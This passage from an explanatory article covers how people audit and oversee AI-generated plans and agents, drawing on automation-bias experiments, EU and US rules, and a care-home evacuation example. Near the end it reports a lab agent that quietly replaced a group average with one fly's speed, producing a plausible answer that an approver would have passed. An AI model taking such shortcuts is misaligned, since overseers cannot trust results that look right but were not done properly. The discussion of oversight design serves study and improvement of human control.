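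An override log becomes useful when somebody checks a sample of it, including plans that reviewers accepted. Suppose Team C handles 1,000 plans and overrides 60. An auditor finds that 12 of the overrides corrected a real error. She then checks 94 of the 940 accepted plans, chosen at random, and finds two that are wrong, which suggests that reviewers missed about 20 errors. The estimated detection rate is 12 / (12 + 20), or about 38%. Because the sample contained only two errors, the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to 70, and the detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. Planting 30 errors gives a tighter estimate for less work, but the audit is based on the AI's real errors.

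An organisation can also use the log to check whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the AI in practice. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article on the human resources site People Managing People, suggests looking for a single case in which the person accountable for a decision overruled the AI. If there is none in a year, the AI may be excellent or the reviewer may feel unable to say no, and the organisation should find out which.

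### Does being answerable make people check?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, along with the task and the interface. Experiments have produced conflicting findings on how much it helps to make reviewers answer for the result.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

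Students have responded more to accountability than pilots have. A thesis by Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick in which accountability improved performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers held them accountable. The pilots may have had less room to improve because they already answer for their flights as part of their job. The same could be true of nurses and engineers.

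In the most relevant experiment, Liu and Wu (2026, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*) randomly divided 96 practising Chinese physicians into four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT and could revise their own.

| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
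|---|---|
| **Nothing specific** | 59.2% |
| **The physician is fully responsible** | 59.6% |
| **The physician and the AI's developers share it equally** | 49.6% |
| **A reminder appears when physician and AI disagree** | 71.7% |

Giving physicians full responsibility made no detectable difference to accuracy. Sharing responsibility may have lowered it, though that result could be chance (p = 0.07). The reminder at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Physicians in both the shared and reminder groups revised their diagnoses more often than the others, but only the reminder group became more accurate. The reminder may therefore have helped physicians decide when to change their minds.

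The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group, so somebody should repeat it before a hospital relies on its results. Liu and Wu also say that people may stop noticing the reminders over time. The reminder can appear only if the physician has already recorded a diagnosis that differs from the AI's. If a manager reads a finished plan without making her own forecast, the software has nothing to compare with the plan. Another experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is due to run until December 2027 and varies whether the participant or somebody else is responsible for an AI tool's errors.

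### Time and the right reviewer

Holding a reviewer responsible for a plan is unfair if she has no time to check it. The review of the care-home plan described earlier took about 17 minutes. Someone with two hours a day for this work can review seven such plans. If ten arrive, three have to wait, go to another reviewer or carry a label saying that nobody has checked them. A daily limit has no effect if all ten are still marked as reviewed.

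CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, quotes an EU rule that people screening cabin baggage should normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then take a break of at least ten minutes. The evidence for this limit is thin, as *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during a session. Nobody seems to have established a similar limit for reading plans, so an organisation would have to find its own, for example by comparing how well reviewers detect planted errors early and late in the day.

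The cost of the AI should also include the time spent on review. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of loan documents that an AI prepares in three minutes and a person then checks for 11 hours. A company that reports only the three minutes will probably press its reviewers to go faster.

A single signature on the whole plan encourages people to approve parts they can't judge. The care home could instead have the nurse sign for medicines and oxygen, the transport officer for the timetable, and the manager for the destination. Somebody also has to sign for how the parts fit together, because neither the nurse nor the transport officer is clearly responsible for oxygen on a bus. The manager is the natural choice, since she sees the whole plan.

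Dividing work between people and AI may help too. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned some parts of a task to people and others to AI in advance. Their results were encouraging but could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had significantly better results, although they may also have differed from the others in other ways. For an evacuation plan, the AI could work out the timetable from the staff's figures, while the staff decide where to go and what each resident needs.

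Reviewers also need to maintain their reviewing skills. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recommends that nuclear regulators periodically review submissions without AI. This would keep staff in practice, and planting errors in those sessions would show whether they still find faults without help. Stein adds that although nuclear reviews have several layers of checking and little time pressure, people can still stop looking for errors after months of reliable AI output, and members of a large team can each assume that someone else has checked.

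### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act names automation bias, and its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems with an awareness that people tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", as quoted by Hunter and colleagues. Overseers must also be able to disregard such a system's output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

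These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Many AI-written plans will probably fall outside Article 14 even then, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A general chatbot that drafts a lesson plan or a project plan is unlikely to be one. The Act also excludes purely military systems. Where Article 14 does apply, it sets no minimum detection rate and does not require tests with planted errors, so an organisation could formally comply even if its reviewers catch very few errors.

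In the US, by contrast, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the Act's conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This requires only that clinicians be able to check the reasons, and the physicians who sent faulty messages to patients show that people who could check often don't.

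### When the AI carries out its own plan

AI agents turn a goal into a plan and then carry it out, for example by running code, editing files or making bookings. OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent in 2025 that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that a person's approval is not enough, because she can step in effectively only if she knows what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. They write that companies tend to add a pause button or a request for approval because that is easier than making the agent's work understandable.

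Their main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tested agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and a person approving the result would have had no reason to object. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps.

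Reading every step an agent takes is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. They recommend that software link each part of the result to the steps behind it. They also want employers to decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to give those people time and training, since otherwise the approver mainly serves to take the blame.

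*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Neither work measures how many more errors people catch under the arrangements it recommends, and Passi and Singh's cases come from one laboratory. Their claim that agents will always need human oversight is in tension with the experiments in which people made a stronger AI's results worse. But those experiments mostly involved single decisions, whereas an agent can take many actions before anyone sees a result.

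The argument applies to a care home that lets an agent run its evacuation. The manager approves a plan with two bus runs, and the agent books the drivers and messages the families. Then a minibus breaks down and the agent rewrites the timetable. The two remaining minibuses hold four wheelchairs each, so two runs can carry only 16 of the 18 wheelchairs. The manager's approval covered only the original plan. She would need an alert when the number of buses changes, and the authority to stop the agent before the first bus leaves.
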